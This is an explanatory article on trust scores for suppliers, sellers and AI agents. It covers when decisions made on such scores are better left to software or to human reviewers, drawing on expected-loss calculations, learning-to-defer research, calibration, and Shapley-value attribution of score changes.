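# Human review of AI trust scores and the use of explanations in high-stakes decisions

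## What trust scores are and how decisions are made on them

A trust score is a number that estimates how far others can rely on a person, an organisation, an account or a piece of software. What counts as reliable depends on the setting. A lender wants to know whether a borrower will repay, a marketplace whether a seller ships genuine goods, and the operator of a computer network whether a program will stay within its permissions. Each makes the same kind of decision many times a day and can settle most cases by comparing the score with a cut-off. The trust decision is what the organisation then does based on the score, such as refusing a loan or suspending an account.

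In some systems, the score triggers the trust decision before anyone looks at the case. In others, a human reviewer sees the score, perhaps with a few sentences of explanation, and makes the decision. Whether the reviewer improves on the score depends partly on what went into it and how much of that the reviewer can see.

### Who receives a score

Credit scoring is the most familiar case, and newer schemes borrow from it. *AGTP Trust and Verification Specification* (Hood, 2026) describes how credit bureaus work, then adapts their approach to software. A bureau collects evidence about a person or business from creditors, public records and payment histories, combines it using a proprietary formula, and gives lenders the resulting score. The American FICO score, for example, ranges from 300 to 850. Two bureaus may give the same person different scores, and the lender decides which to trust.

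Online sellers have scores too. According to Amazon's *Account Health Rating*, a new seller starts at 200 on a scale from 0 to 1,000, typically loses two to eight points for each policy breach, and gains four points for every 200 orders fulfilled in the last 180 days. A seller who loses eight points therefore needs 400 orders to regain them, unless they successfully dispute the breach. Amazon does not publish the exact point values. The score can also drop when the seller has done nothing wrong, because orders older than 180 days no longer count, so a seller can lose points when sales slow.

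Payment companies score individual transactions. Stripe's *Fraud scores explained* describes scores that combine many small signals, each of which might look ordinary alone. On these scales, a high number means a high risk of fraud.

AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own and interact with other programs to do so, are the newest parties to receive trust scores. Microsoft (2026) has published a toolkit that rates agents from 0 to 1,000 in five tiers. In a code sample, an agent must score at least 700 for another agent to accept it. The score declines over time without new positive signals, so an agent can lose standing through inactivity, as a marketplace seller can.

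Some registries publish raw feedback but no trust score. ERC-8004, a blockchain registry of AI agents, makes users' feedback public and, as *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) points out, leaves each user to choose how to combine it. Two users can therefore calculate different scores for the same agent at the same time without either making an arithmetic error. The study also found that people can manipulate the feedback and that nothing ties it to verifiable transactions. Changing the formula won't fix these problems.

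### Four ways to compute a score

Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *LLM4Trust*, sort the established methods into three families and consider language models as a fourth.

The simplest trust score is a weighted sum. A designer scores each relevant factor, multiplies each score by a weight, and adds the results. *AgentAudit* (2026) does this for AI agents, using ten component scores, including security, memory and choice of tools, and weights that add up to one. The arithmetic is easy to follow, but someone has to choose the weights, and Wang and colleagues note that weights chosen for one setting work poorly in another.

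Rule-based inference describes trust by several quantities and combines them by fixed rules. OpinionWalk, for example, represents trust as four numbers and passes it along chains of acquaintance. If A trusts B and B trusts C, then A may trust C to a lesser extent. Designers can also apply a rule to a summed score. In *AgentAudit*, a score of 29.9 or below for security, tool faithfulness or execution integrity caps the total at 30. If all ten components had equal weight, an agent with 29 for security and 100 for everything else would average 92.9, but the cap would reduce its total to 30. Someone who saw only the 30 could not tell one serious fault from general mediocrity, so it matters that the report also includes the ten component scores.

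Trained models learn their weights or rules from large numbers of past cases. Wang and colleagues describe these models as highly accurate, but the models need labelled examples that are hard to obtain, and most do not explain individual results.

A language model needs few or no examples. It receives the record as text and writes an assessment with its reasoning. Wang and colleagues compared this approach with ten existing methods.

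The method used to calculate a score affects how people can explain a change in it. With a plain weighted sum, they can subtract each factor's old contribution from its new one to see how much of the change it caused. If the score comes from a trained model, they need a separate technique to divide the change among its causes.

### A small calculation

Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, proposed a formula for online trading that turns a record of good and bad dealings into an estimate of the chance that the next one goes well. Count the good outcomes and add one, then divide by the number of all outcomes plus two:

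score = (good + 1) / (good + bad + 2)

A supplier with seven good deliveries and one bad one gets (7 + 1) / (7 + 1 + 2) = 0.8. A supplier with no record gets 0.5. The added 1 and 2 also keep a short record from producing an extreme score. A supplier with a single good delivery gets 0.67, although its raw success rate is 100%. The formula is named after the beta distribution, a curve that shows how plausible each success rate is given the record. The score is the mean of that curve, which narrows as outcomes accumulate.

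The single number leaves out the width of the curve, which shows how uncertain the score is. A stranger with no history scores 0.5, and so does a supplier with 50 good deliveries and 50 bad ones, since 51/102 is also one half. The buyer knows nothing about the stranger but has good evidence that about half of the other supplier's deliveries are bad. A cut-off applied to the score would accept both or reject both.

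Old behaviour may be a poor guide to present behaviour, so Jøsang and Ismail add a forgetting factor, a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks the weight of every earlier outcome each time a new one arrives. With a factor of 0.9, a supplier with seven good deliveries followed by a bad one scores 0.74, while a supplier with one bad delivery followed by seven good ones scores 0.81. Their totals are identical, but a threshold of 0.8 would separate them.

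A formula of this kind cannot detect when someone has built up a good record in order to abuse it. Jøsang and Ismail describe how three men tried to sell a fake painting on eBay for $135,805. Two of them had earned good ratings by praising each other and making some honest sales. The sale fell through because the buyer became suspicious. Scores can also mislead without any dishonesty. In a novel case, meaning one unlike those used to build the scoring system, the system's past accuracy is weak evidence that its score is right.

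### From a score to a decision

Suppose a company rates its suppliers from 0 to 100 and has a rule to suspend any that score below 80. One supplier's score falls from 89 to 76, and a buyer in the purchasing department must decide whether to suspend it.

The rule depends only on which side of 80 the supplier's score is on, so a drop from 81 to 79 would trigger it but a drop from 100 to 81 would not. What happened between the two dates doesn't affect the outcome, but the buyer would want to know, and there are methods for dividing the 13 points among their causes. Either decision can be a mistake. Suspending a sound supplier may stop a production line and ruin a small firm, while keeping a failing one may let defective parts through.

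Under full automation, software suspends the supplier as soon as the score of 76 comes in. *Skillsets on the Chain* (2026) proposes this for AI agents. Each agent has a long-run score, and every new check of one of its skills updates that score by a moving average, which is the old score times a factor plus the new result times one minus that factor. If the factor is 0.9, an agent at 0.80 whose latest check comes out at 0.20 drops to 0.74. Once the score falls below a revocation threshold, a program on the blockchain can blacklist the agent's cryptographic key or confiscate its deposited credits. One reason to leave people out of such decisions is speed. The policy engine in Microsoft's toolkit checks each of an agent's actions before it happens, in under a tenth of a millisecond for nearly all actions, which is too fast for a person to take part.

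With a human in the loop, the buyer judges the case before any suspension takes effect and can decide against it. Many systems use human review for only part of the score range. Stripe describes businesses that let low-risk payments through, decline those above a set level, and send the ones in between to a person. The default rules in Stripe's *Fraud prevention rules* similarly block payments rated "highest" and send those rated "elevated" for review, though Stripe now marks the blocking rule as deprecated and offers thresholds that adjust.

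The label "manual review" can be misleading because the payment may already have gone through when the reviewer opens the case. Stripe's *Transaction risk prevention* includes a sample record of a payment in the manual review queue with a score of 68 and a rating of "elevated". The record shows that the card network has approved the payment, and Stripe allows payments at this level by default.

In after-the-fact review, the decision takes effect and a person considers it later, often because the scored party complains. A company could suspend a supplier that scores 76, for example, and wait for an appeal. Amazon combines this kind of review with a short delay. A seller with 200 points or more is "Healthy", one with 100 to 199 is "At Risk", and one with 99 or fewer is eligible for deactivation. A critical violation, such as a counterfeit product confirmed by a test purchase, immediately reduces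 the score to zero. The seller then has three days to address the violation, during which a specialist may telephone to help. If the seller does not resolve it in that time, Amazon deactivates the account until an appeal succeeds. If it suspects fraud, Amazon may deactivate the account at once, whatever the score. The practical difference from having a human in the loop is who is harmed by the wait, since a seller whose account is closed by mistake loses sales until somebody reads the appeal.

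### Two specifications for scoring AI agents

AI agents often deal with agents that belong to strangers, and two current documents propose a common format for agents' trust scores. The documents differ on how much of the calculation a user should be able to see.

AGTP-TRUST is Hood's specification for agents that communicate through a protocol called AGTP. It requires a trust score between 0 and 1, along with the time it was computed and the issuing authority's signature. A score of 0.5 is neutral, and a newly registered agent should start between 0.40 and 0.60. Hood keeps the score separate from the agent's trust tier, which records how strongly its identity has been verified, so an agent with a fully verified identity can still score 0.30 for its behaviour.

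The issuer sets the formula for the score, as credit bureaus do. An issuer that combines several inputs "SHOULD" publish them, which in internet specifications means a strong recommendation that allows exceptions. Hood lists five inputs: the provenance of the agent's identity, technical evidence about how it runs, its past behaviour, its reputation among other agents, and its compliance with policy. The breakdown is for information only, and decisions are based on the total score unless the user applies its own weights.

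In the sample record, four of the five parts have values (0.95, 0.80, 0.70 and 0.85). Their mean is 0.825, but the published score is 0.78. The gap is consistent with Hood's advice that issuers let a low value on an essential dimension lower the overall score. But a reviewer who has the parts and not the formula cannot work out why the score is 0.78, and could not explain a change in it either. Hood recommends that issuers publish their method but does not require it.

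AGTP-TRUST also sets no thresholds. As an illustration, Hood describes accepting every request from agents above a cut-off and sending the rest to human review. In the supplier's case, a score of 76 would then send the file to the buyer for review, and nobody would be suspended. AGTP-TRUST also recommends that a score used for a purchase be no more than 30 seconds old, compared with 24 hours for a simple query. This is awkward for human reviewers, because a person who spent an hour on a purchase would need a new score at the end, and it might differ from the first.

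HCS-25 comes from Hashgraph Online, a group that writes specifications for use with distributed ledgers. In Hashgraph Online's *HCS-25 AI Trust Score* the score is a weighted mean on a scale from 0 to 100, and the inputs, weights and components are all public, so that anyone can recompute it. The sample record has components of 99.7 for availability, 73.1 for credibility on an outside marketplace, 92.3 and 85 for the quality and coverage of checks on the agent's output, and 86 for an arithmetic test. The arithmetic test has a weight of one half and the others a weight of one:

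(99.7 + 73.1 + 92.3 + 85 + 0.5 × 86) / 4.5 = 87.4

A reader can check that sum but not the 0.78 in AGTP-TRUST. Each record also has a timestamp and the version number of the weights.

Openness of this kind lets people see questionable choices but doesn't make them good ones. In the default catalogue, an agent's win rate in Chatbot Arena, which pits models against each other in pairs, has a weight of six, while independent checks on its actual output have a weight of one. Another questionable choice is how to treat missing data. Hashgraph Online's *HCS-25 (Appendix)* allows a missing test result either to count as zero or to drop out of the calculation, depending on how the issuer classes the test. If the agent in the sample record had failed to answer the arithmetic test, counting it as zero would lower the score to 77.8, while leaving it out would give 87.5. With a threshold of 80, the agent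 would be suspended in a system that used the first method but not in one that used the second. The appendix also lets implementers set their own weights, which weakens the promise that scores will be comparable across registries.

Neither document is an adopted standard. AGTP-TRUST is an Internet-Draft, a working paper that individuals can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force, the body that develops internet standards. Version 03 is dated 30 October 2026 and expires on 3 May 2027. Hood calls it an early working draft in which the list of dimensions and the method of computation are still placeholders. Hashgraph Online describes HCS-25 as both a "draft method" and an "open standard", and labels its page "In progress". Hiero, a project under Linux Foundation Decentralized Trust, now maintains the group's specifications. HCS-25 therefore has a neutral maintainer, but this does not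 mean that the people who would have to use it have adopted it.

Both documents break down a score at a single point in time. To learn why the score changed, a reader has to compare two records, and with AGTP-TRUST even that may not be enough.

### How people rely on scores

Giving the buyer the final decision helps only if the buyer uses the score well. Automation bias is the tendency to favour an automated system's recommendations over other evidence and to miss problems the system does not flag. A buyer with this bias would suspend the supplier over its score of 76 even if the buyer had delivery records showing that the score was wrong. Following a wrong score, for any reason, is called overreliance.

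Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, a reluctance to use an algorithm's judgement even when it is more accurate than a person's. It often develops after someone sees the algorithm make a mistake. For example, a buyer who remembers one false alarm from last year may approve a flagged supplier without checking it.

Appropriate reliance means following the score when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong. The rate at which reviewers disagree with a system does not measure this. Suppose a rule gives the right answer for 90 of 100 suppliers, and a buyer overrules it ten times. The buyer overrules 10% of the answers in any case, but all 100 decisions are right if those ten answers were the wrong ones, and only 80 are right if the rule had all ten correct.

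Complementary performance is the stricter test: the person and the system together must decide better than either does alone. If the rule alone is right in 90 cases and the buyer alone in 80, the two together must be right in more than 90. A result of 85 would show that the score helped the buyer, but that the company would have done better using the rule alone.

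## Arguments for and against letting the score decide

A company that scores its suppliers, sellers or customers has to choose which cases to leave to software and which to send to a person. In decision theory, the study of choice under uncertainty, the expected loss of an action is the loss it would cause if it were a mistake, multiplied by the chance that it is one. The theory's rule is to send a case to a reviewer when the cost of the review plus the expected loss from the reviewer's errors is less than the expected loss of the best automatic action.

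### The rule applied to one supplier

A supplier's score has fallen from 89 to 76, and we assume that 15% of suppliers with such a record are acting in bad faith. Suspending a sound supplier costs $100,000, counting the harm to both firms, and keeping a bad one costs $400,000. The expected loss is therefore 0.85 × $100,000 = $85,000 from suspending the supplier and 0.15 × $400,000 = $60,000 from keeping it. If software has to choose, it should let the supplier continue because the expected loss is lower.

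Now add a buyer whose review costs $2,000 and who catches 80% of bad suppliers and clears 90% of good ones. This buyer misses one bad supplier in five and wrongly suspends one good supplier in ten:

2,000 + (0.15 × 0.20 × 400,000) + (0.85 × 0.10 × 100,000) = 22,500

The review saves $37,500 compared with the best automatic action. A buyer who suspends everyone the system flags saves nothing, because the company loses as much as it would if suspension were automatic and also pays for the review.

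| Arrangement | Expected loss | With both losses 100 times smaller |
|---|---|---|
| Software suspends | $85,000 | $850 |
| Software lets the supplier continue | $60,000 | $600 |
| The buyer judges the case | $22,500 | $2,205 |
| The buyer suspends everyone flagged | $87,000 | $2,850 |

With the smaller losses, automation is cheaper because the review alone costs more than either mistake is likely to. Automation becomes the cheaper option when the losses fall to about a twentieth of their original size, or roughly $5,000 and $20,000.

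At the original costs, review is the cheapest option when the chance that the supplier is acting in bad faith is between about 4% and 52%. Below that range, the company should let the supplier continue, and above it, software should suspend the supplier. This supports sending only cases with mid-range scores to human reviewers, a common practice among Stripe's customers.

The company's existing rule suspends every supplier below 80, which in this case costs $85,000. Lowering the cut-off enough to keep this supplier would save $25,000 without any human review. A company will therefore overrate its reviewers if it compares them with a badly placed cut-off.

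In practice, the inputs are hard to find. A company that suspends a supplier rarely learns whether that supplier would have delivered, so it has little evidence of how many good suppliers its buyers clear.

### From rejecting a case to choosing who decides it

Computer scientists reached a similar rule by asking when a model should decline to answer, which they call a reject option. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) traces its study to work by Chow and by Hellman in 1970. *A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences* (2025) gives a general form of Chow's rule, which rejects a case when the expected loss from the model's answer is at least the penalty for rejecting. If the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer and 0.1 for a rejection, the model should answer only when its best answer has more than a 90% chance of being right.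 *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) lets the penalty for rejection vary between cases, as it would if one supplier's file took a day to read and another's took ten minutes.

Chow's rule sets a fixed penalty for handing a case over but ignores how well the next person will handle it. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, proposed learning to defer, which replaces the fixed penalty with the next decision-maker's expected loss on that case. Their example is a model that is poor at detecting melanomas without pigment. With a reject option, it would pass doubtful cases of this kind to a doctor, but if the doctor is even worse at them, the model should answer despite its uncertainty. Madras and colleagues prove that learning to defer reduces to the reject option when the decision-maker's expected loss is the same for every case.

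When all mistakes are equally bad and review takes no time or money, the system should defer if the expert is at least as likely as the model to be right about the case. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) states this rule formally. Under it, a system that is 95% sure should still defer to a buyer who is right about 97% of such suppliers, but a system that is only 60% sure should not defer to a buyer who is right about 55% of them.

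Raghu, Blumer and colleagues (2019), in *The Algorithmic Automation Problem*, showed that dividing cases well between a neural network and doctors can produce fewer errors than using either alone. They trained the network to decide whether photographs of the retina showed diabetic eye disease serious enough to refer to a specialist. They compared its answers, and those of individual doctors, with diagnoses that several doctors had agreed on after discussion. Doctors were wrong about 5.5% of the time and the network about 4%. Giving some images to the network and the rest to doctors reduced the error rate to about 3.5%.

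Part of that gain came from the roughly 5% of images on which doctors were more reliable than the network. The rest came from having more doctors look at each remaining image, which was possible because they no longer had to grade every image.

Raghu and colleagues also considered an organisation that treats a machine's error as worse than a person's, perhaps because people find it harder to notice and correct. Even that organisation could let the network decide some cases, however heavily it weighed the network's errors. The network made no errors on the 35% of images about which it was least uncertain, and a separate model trained to predict errors raised that share to 44%. This finding comes from one set of images, and a company could not assume that next year's suppliers would include a similar error-free group. The study also used grades that doctors had already given, so it does not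 show how they would have decided if they had seen the network's answer.

Fraud review is closer to trust scores. In *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (2024), an alert model screens applications and a second system assigns the alerts to analysts. The second system must weigh the cost of rejecting a legitimate applicant against the cost of accepting a fraudulent one, without giving analysts more work than they have time for. Because real analyst decisions are expensive to collect, *FiFAR* (Alves, 2023) simulates 50 fraud analysts with different biases. This allows many tests, but the results depend on how realistic the simulated analysts are.

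When there isn't time to review every case, people should review those where doing so reduces the expected loss most. Suppose a second supplier has a 40% chance of bad faith, but the losses are only a tenth as large as in the first case. Automatic suspension has an expected loss of $6,000 and review has one of $5,800, so review saves $200. A buyer with time for one file should read the first supplier's, where review saves $37,500, even though the second supplier is far more likely to be acting in bad faith.

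### Why two good judgements can combine badly

Learning to defer assigns each case to either the human or the model, whereas a buyer who sees the score combines it with their own judgement. *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (Peng, Garg and Kleinberg, 2024) shows that this can go wrong even when both parties are calibrated, meaning that of the cases to which a party gives a 70% chance, 70% turn out that way.

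For example, suppose that 70 of 100 suppliers are good and 30 are bad. The scoring system gives 75 suppliers an 80% chance of being good, and 60 of them are. It gives the other 25 a 40% chance, and 10 of them are good. The buyer's estimates are equally reliable, but the buyer gives a 40% chance to a different 25 suppliers. Either party alone would approve 60 good suppliers and refuse 15 bad ones, making 75 correct decisions.

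If the company follows whichever party is more confident, it approves all 100 suppliers and is right about only 70. Every supplier has at least one 80% estimate, which is further from even odds than a 40% one.

Other ways of combining the estimates have the same problem. Peng and colleagues prove that any fixed rule for turning the two probabilities into a yes or no, including averaging them, will in some settings do worse than the less accurate party, unless it essentially always follows the same party. The one exception is when a party is completely certain, so the company can safely follow a calibrated buyer who is certain, whatever the score.

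The theorem concerns what can happen, so experiments are needed to find out how often it does. Peng and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which most studies found no complementary performance.

One remedy is to record both parties' estimates alongside the outcomes. In the example, the company would find that 60% of suppliers are bad when either party gives a 40% chance. If it refused all 50 of those suppliers, it would judge 80 of the 100 correctly. The exception for certainty suggests a simpler arrangement where the score decides by default and the buyer overrules it only with conclusive evidence, such as proof that a damning inspection report belongs to another firm.

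### The broken leg and the record of formulas

A person may know something decisive that the score leaves out. In the best-known example, from the psychologist Paul Meehl, a formula may predict well whether someone will go to the cinema this week, but anyone who knows that the person has just broken a leg can do better. No designer can list every such event in advance, so there will always be cases like this.

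Meehl nevertheless defended formulas. In a 1954 book he compared clinicians' predictions with statistical ones and found that the statistical ones were usually at least as accurate. *The Value of Context* (Iakovlev and Liang, 2024) cites more recent studies in which machine learning outperformed experts at medical diagnosis, at predicting workers' productivity, and at predicting misconduct by defendants awaiting trial. It also cites studies in which people became less accurate after receiving an algorithm's recommendation.

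These two observations are compatible, because a broken leg is rare and people can believe they have found one when they have not. If a formula is right about 90 suppliers in 100, a buyer who overrules it 20 times cannot improve on it, because at most ten of those changes can correct errors and the rest introduce new ones. Overruling a score therefore helps only when people do it sparingly and well, which is one reason to look at the records of judges and of child-welfare screeners in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania.

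Iakovlev and Liang ask how much a person gains from choosing what to find out. In their model, a machine sees a large, fixed set of facts about everyone, while a person sees fewer facts but can ask about different ones in each case. They tilt the comparison in the person's favor by assuming that the conversation brings out whichever facts help the scored party most. They call the resulting improvement the value of context.

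They find that, on average, this value shrinks towards zero as the number of possible facts grows, provided that nobody knows beforehand which of the less familiar facts matter. More facts give the person more to choose from, but they also make any small selection less informative, because the facts left out can combine in more ways to change what the selection means. The second effect grows faster. With enough facts, a scored party who wants an accurate evaluation should therefore choose the machine. In one of their examples, where the person sees 10% of the facts and the machine 90%, this already holds with 14 facts.

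The result can fail when a few facts contain most of the information and the person can learn all of them, or when someone already knows which fact matters. For example, a buyer could learn from one phone call that a port strike delayed all of the supplier's shipments in March, but no conversation would reveal a faint pattern across thousands of invoices. The case for human review is therefore strongest when the buyer knows what to ask and the score's designers did not think to include that information.

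Iakovlev and Liang add that a scored party who dislikes risk may prefer a human evaluator anyway, because an evaluation that uses fewer facts tends to stay closer to the average and so is less likely to be very bad. A supplier's wish for a human decision is therefore weak evidence that the human decides more accurately. Iakovlev and Liang's model also assumes that both evaluators reason correctly from what they see, which favors the human reviewer. It omits information that only a person may see, for instance for privacy reasons, and this omission works against the reviewer.

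### Reviewers who vary, and the cost of waiting

Unlike a formula, people can judge the same case differently at different times of day. Mou and colleagues cite a mammography study of 197 radiologists, whose specificity, the share of healthy patients correctly cleared, was 82.74% in the early morning and 71.70% in the late morning. If the buyer's success at clearing good suppliers fell by the same 11 percentage points, from 90% to about 79%, the expected loss would rise from $22,500 to about $31,900. Review would still be better than automation for this supplier, but automation could be better in a case with less at stake.

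Mou and colleagues built a system that tracks an expert's recent record and sends that expert fewer cases when the record worsens. It was more accurate than standard learning-to-defer methods in tests on images, chest X-rays and hate speech, but the experts in these tests were simulated. To use the system, a company would also need to find out fairly quickly whether its buyers had been right.

The choice of cases can also affect reviewers. In *Too Much of the Same*, Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026) found that deferral methods send people a disproportionate share of whichever class is rare in the training data. In one set of chest X-rays, the rarer diagnosis made up 3.21% of training images. Methods that sent people about 10% of all images sent them between 38% and 48% of the images with that diagnosis.

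Pesenti and colleagues then asked 226 people to sort 150 pictures of galaxies into smooth and not smooth. Participants classified 72% of the smooth galaxies correctly when half the pictures showed smooth ones, but only 62% when 90% did. People did worse on whichever class was more common, possibly because a long run of identical answers made them expect a change.

A buyer whose queue is 85% good suppliers might similarly suspend a sound firm because a bad one seems due. It is unclear how far the finding applies to buyers, since the participants were not experts and nobody told them whether their answers were right. Still, it means a company cannot assume that its buyers' accuracy on an ordinary mix of suppliers will hold for the cases it escalates.

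Human review also causes delay. If each day the case stays open costs the company $5,000, the advantage of reviewing the supplier disappears after seven and a half days. For a software agent in the middle of a purchase, even a few minutes may be too long, so automation may be the only practical choice unless the company can hold the transaction.

### What should trigger a review

Many systems send a case to a person when the model's confidence is low. This works well only if the model estimates its own accuracy well. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) reports that Chow's rule for rejecting uncertain cases assumed complete knowledge of the probabilities, and that Fumera and colleagues later showed the rule performs poorly when the estimated probabilities are far off.

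Hendrickx and colleagues distinguish two reasons for rejecting a case. The case may be ambiguous because similar suppliers have turned out both good and bad, and a model trained on them can give odds near 50%. Or the case may be novel, so that the model must extrapolate and may assign 99% confidence with no good basis for it.

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) measured this problem in models that classify satellite images. They added simulated cloud and checked whether confidence fell along with accuracy. Under the heaviest cloud, average accuracy dropped to 15%, but a rule for withholding low-confidence answers still let almost all answers through. Two common methods of correcting confidence could not compensate for this. A third roughly halved the calibration error under severe cloud but tripled it on clear images.

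Judging satellite images is very different from judging suppliers, but the same difficulty arises in language models, which some newer systems use to assess trust. The training method in *CALIBER* (2026) brought language models' confidence closer to their accuracy on two sets of unfamiliar questions, but gaps remained.

In the supplier example, misplaced confidence would cancel the review when the company most needs it. Suppose the supplier is of a new kind, and the system estimates a 1% chance of bad faith when the real chance is 15%. At 1%, the expected loss is $4,000 from continuing and $12,700 from review, so the case never reaches the buyer. The company unknowingly accepts an expected loss of $60,000, which review would have reduced to $22,500.

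A separate novelty check avoids relying on the model's confidence. Hendrickx and colleagues describe filters that compare each new case with the training data before it reaches the model. Because these filters don't use the model's output, they often fail to identify the cases the model tends to get wrong. For example, the model may correctly score an unusual supplier but get an ordinary-looking one wrong. Experiments can test whether people do any better than software on unfamiliar cases.

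Even an accurate estimate of risk does not show whether a review would help. In *Calibration Is Not Control*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) studied language-model agents doing tasks in a simulated household. They replayed each task to the same point and tried three actions from there: letting the agent continue, handing the task to an expert, or giving up. Where the estimated risk of failure was above 0.7, handing over was the best choice in 46% of cases and giving up in 48%. In many of the high-risk cases, even an expert could no longer rescue the task.

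Correcting the agents' confidence scores reduced their calibration error from 0.463 to 0.006 but did not improve the decisions based on them. The correction kept the cases in the same order, so any cut-off on the new scale had an equivalent on the old one. Zhang and colleagues had more success with a controller trained on what happened after a handover. In a live test on 300 new tasks, it handed over 35%, compared with 48% for a controller that relied on the risk of failure, and the success rate rose from 37% to 45%. The handovers in that test went to a stronger AI model, so the result is only indirect evidence about human reviewers. The gains were small on two sets of reasoning questions.

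In supplier review, the equivalent would be to escalate the kinds of cases in which buyers have improved the outcome. A supplier whose bank has confirmed its insolvency is high-risk, but having a buyer review the case would not improve the decision.

High stakes need a separate trigger for human review because the system's confidence does not reflect them. Suppose the system is 95% sure that a supplier is sound, leaving a 5% chance of bad faith. At the original costs, continuing has an expected loss of $20,000 and review has one of $15,500, so the buyer should look at the file. If the losses were a hundred times smaller, the system would be just as confident, but the expected loss would be $200 for continuing and $2,135 for review, so software should decide.

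*Tiered Agentic Oversight* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) presents a medical system with both kinds of trigger. Language-model agents in roles such as nurse and specialist assess a case and report its level of risk and their confidence. An agent can recommend sending the case to a higher tier, and the system can request human review. These requests often came when confidence was high, and those made when it exceeded 0.90 mostly concerned cases that the system had rated as high or critical risk. A trigger based only on low confidence would have missed these cases. In a separate study, feedback from clinicians raised the system's accuracy at medical triage from 40% to 60%.

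The agents in that system rate the risk themselves, so an agent that fails to recognise a dangerous case may also fail to escalate it. A company can reduce this danger by setting some triggers for human review in advance, for example by requiring a person to approve the suspension of any supplier that gets most of its income from the company. *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (Cheng, Cheng and Siu, 2026) similarly proposes that a human authorise actions that are high-risk or low-confidence, though it illustrates the idea with an example and does not test it.

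### Irreversible harm, gaming and accountability

The calculation for the supplier counted the harm to both firms. But the company may bear only $10,000 of the $100,000 cost of a wrongful suspension, while the supplier bears the rest. If the company counts only its own share, automatic suspension looks best, with an expected loss of $8,500 compared with $14,850 for review. A company can therefore apply the rule correctly to its own costs and still automate decisions that are ruinous for others.

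The same figures would justify automatic suspension if an appeal could restore a sound supplier within days, reducing the total harm to $10,000. When harm is reversible, review can often wait until someone complains. But a supplier that goes bankrupt while waiting gains little from winning its appeal, so irreversible harm is a strong reason to review the case before deciding.

Gaming is a weaker argument for human review when only low and middling scores are reviewed, because a successful cheat never reaches the reviewer. Anyone who knows the cut-off can aim to stay just above it. The sellers of the fake painting on eBay had good ratings, so a queue of poorly rated sellers would not have included them. A person might notice what a formula misses, such as a seller whose praise all comes from accounts opened in the same week, but finding successful cheats requires random checks among high scorers,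 which the company would have to pay for separately.

Scored parties can also try to influence a reviewer by choosing what to disclose. Iakovlev and Liang find that selective disclosure gains the scored party little on average when many facts could matter and the evaluator allows for the selection. They assume that everything disclosed is true, so their result does not protect a buyer who cannot check a supplier's story.

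Accountability could justify human review even where the review does not improve accuracy. A supplier facing ruin can reasonably expect an answer from someone who can explain and reverse the decision. Some laws also require human involvement. Cheng and colleagues want systems to record who approved or overrode each action and the information behind it, so that an organisation can later work out what went wrong and who was responsible.

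*Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) also notes that responsibility can become unclear when a model and a person decide together. The records would list the buyer who suspends everyone flagged as the decision-maker, even though the score determined every outcome. Holding that buyer responsible is fair only if the company gave them time to look beyond the score and the authority to disagree with it. If software decides alone, the company can still identify the manager who set the cut-off at 80 and hold them responsible for the resulting suspensions.

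## How a change in a score is traced to its causes and put into words

A buyer who sees that a supplier's score has fallen from 89 to 76 may ask why the score is 76, or why it fell by 13 points. The two questions can have different answers. Suppose the company rates each supplier from 0 to 100 for punctuality, freedom from disputes and verified identity, and the score is a weighted sum of these ratings. The supplier's ratings are now 90, 60 and 100, and the weights are 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1:

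(0.4 × 90) + (0.5 × 60) + (0.1 × 100) = 36 + 30 + 10 = 76

The supplier's score is 24 points short of perfect. Disputes account for 20 of those points and imperfect punctuality for 4. This breakdown explains the current score but not why it fell, because disputes would account for the same 20 points even if the disputes rating had been 60 for years.

The buyer needs the earlier figures to explain the fall in the score. The ratings were 90, 80 and 100, with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, which gave a score of 89. Since then, the supplier's disputes rating has dropped by 20, and the company has adopted a new version of its scoring model that gives disputes more weight and the other two ratings less.

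Subtracting each factor's old contribution from its new one works only if the weights stay the same. Here, punctuality's contribution fell from 45 to 36 and identity's from 20 to 10, while disputes' contribution rose from 24 to 30. These changes add up to −13, but they make it look as if the supplier lost points for punctuality and identity, where its ratings had not changed, and gained 6 points for disputes, where its rating got worse.

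### Splitting the fall between new facts and a new model

Budhathoki, Michailidis and Janzing (2022), in *Explaining the root causes of unit-level changes*, show how to divide a change in a supplier's score between new facts about the supplier and a new version of the model. Most methods for explaining a prediction assume that the model stays fixed, so they cannot attribute any of the change to a new version. This method compares the two scores the supplier received with the two it would have received if only the facts or only the model had changed.

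| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Old facts | 89 | 86 |
| New facts | 83 | 76 |

If the facts change before the model does, the score drops by 6 to 83, and the new model then lowers it by another 7. If the model changes first, the score drops by 3 to 86, and the new facts then lower it by another 10. The same disputes lower the supplier's score by either 6 or 10 points, depending on the order.

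Budhathoki and colleagues remove this dependence on order with the Shapley value, a rule that Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing the gains of a cooperative game among its players. It averages each cause's contribution over every possible order. Let f₁ and f₂ be the old and new models, and x₁ and x₂ the old and new facts. Then:

effect of new facts = ½ [f₁(x₂) − f₁(x₁)] + ½ [f₂(x₂) − f₂(x₁)]

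effect of new model = ½ [f₂(x₁) − f₁(x₁)] + ½ [f₂(x₂) − f₁(x₂)]

For the supplier, the new facts account for ½(83 − 89) + ½(76 − 86) = −8, and the new model for ½(86 − 89) + ½(76 − 83) = −5.

When the score is a weighted sum, the formulas become simpler. The effect of a change in one rating is the change multiplied by the average of its old and new weights:

effect of disputes rating = (0.3 + 0.5)/2 × (60 − 80) = −8

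The effect of the new model is the change in each weight multiplied by the average of the old and new ratings, added up over all the ratings:

effect of new model = (−0.1 × 90) + (0.2 × 70) + (−0.1 × 100) = −9 + 14 − 10 = −5

The weights add up to one, so any weight that disputes gain comes from ratings on which this supplier does better. The +14 therefore does not mean that the heavier weight on disputes helped the supplier, and only the total of −5 is useful to the buyer.

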